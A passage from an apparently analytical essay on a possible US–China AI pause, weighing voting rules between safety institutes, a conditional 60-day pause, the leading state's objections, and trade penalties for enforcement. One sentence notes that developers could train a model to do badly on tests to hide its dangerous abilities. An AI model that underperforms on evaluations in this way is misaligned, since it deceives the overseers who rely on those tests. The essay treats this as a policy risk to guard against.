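| Who must declare the danger | Real dangers recognized | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two institutes | 64% | 1% |
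| Either of two institutes | 96% | 19% |
| Two out of three institutes | 90% | 3% |

A government that doubts the danger will want to require both countries' safety institutes to agree, while one that fears it will want either institute's judgment to be enough. The third rule, which gives an outsider the deciding vote, seems best in principle, but Washington and Beijing would both have to accept it. Several governments have formed a network of their safety institutes, but China was not a founding member. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could take advice from expert panels and then settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, but two rival powers can't settle a dispute between themselves by majority.

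The institutes' mistakes would not be independent either. Each institute would work for a government with its own companies to protect, and an American institute might find a Chinese model dangerous more readily than an American one. Automatic tests would leave less room for favouritism, but developers could hide a model's dangerous abilities by training it to do badly on the tests.

The parties might instead agree on what to do while they argue about a risk. For example, an alarm from either institute could start a 60-day pause, which would continue after that only if both institutes confirmed the danger. The pause would give the worried side time to present its evidence, and a false alarm would delay the sceptic by two months. The pause would not help if the sceptic refused to be convinced, and a government could raise false alarms to delay a rival that was ahead.

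### Objections from the leading state

Many critics think the United States would lose the most from a moratorium because it is ahead. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that shortly after a public call for a ban, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

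This is a good argument against pausing alone but a weaker one against a mutual pause. In the model, if the leader has a 90% chance of winning and C is 1, it expects 0.90 from a mutual pause and 0.62 from a mutual race, because a pause preserves its lead and removes the danger. The laggard expects 0.10 from a mutual pause and 0.23 from racing alone, so it is the one with a reason to refuse. But a real pause might not preserve the lead. China could use the time to improve its chips, which Bessent thinks are "probably many years behind", and American companies would lose some of the advantage of their earlier start.

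Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, gives a different reason for low expectations. VOA reported that he told a panel China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, and that September's modest results may be near the limit of what the current relationship allows. But he thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

Others regard such agreements as unnecessary because they expect AI to remain controllable or to develop slowly. If they are right, a moratorium would needlessly delay medical and economic benefits, while an incident channel or a conditional treaty would do much less harm. The conditional treaty would still require developers to undergo audits, and institutes might raise false alarms. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States would not permit rules that "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology".

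The Soviet germ weapons programme supports the objection that nobody could verify an agreement. A country that fears the agreement's collapse can be deterred from cheating even if inspectors aren't certain to catch it, but a country that sees no danger needs another penalty. Trade restrictions could be that penalty, as they were for countries that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol. The AI talks already take place within the trade consultations, which would make it easier to tie tariffs or chip licences to compliance. But this also means that other trade disputes could disrupt the talks. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November chip restrictions, and the two countries' trade truce comes up for renewal in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.
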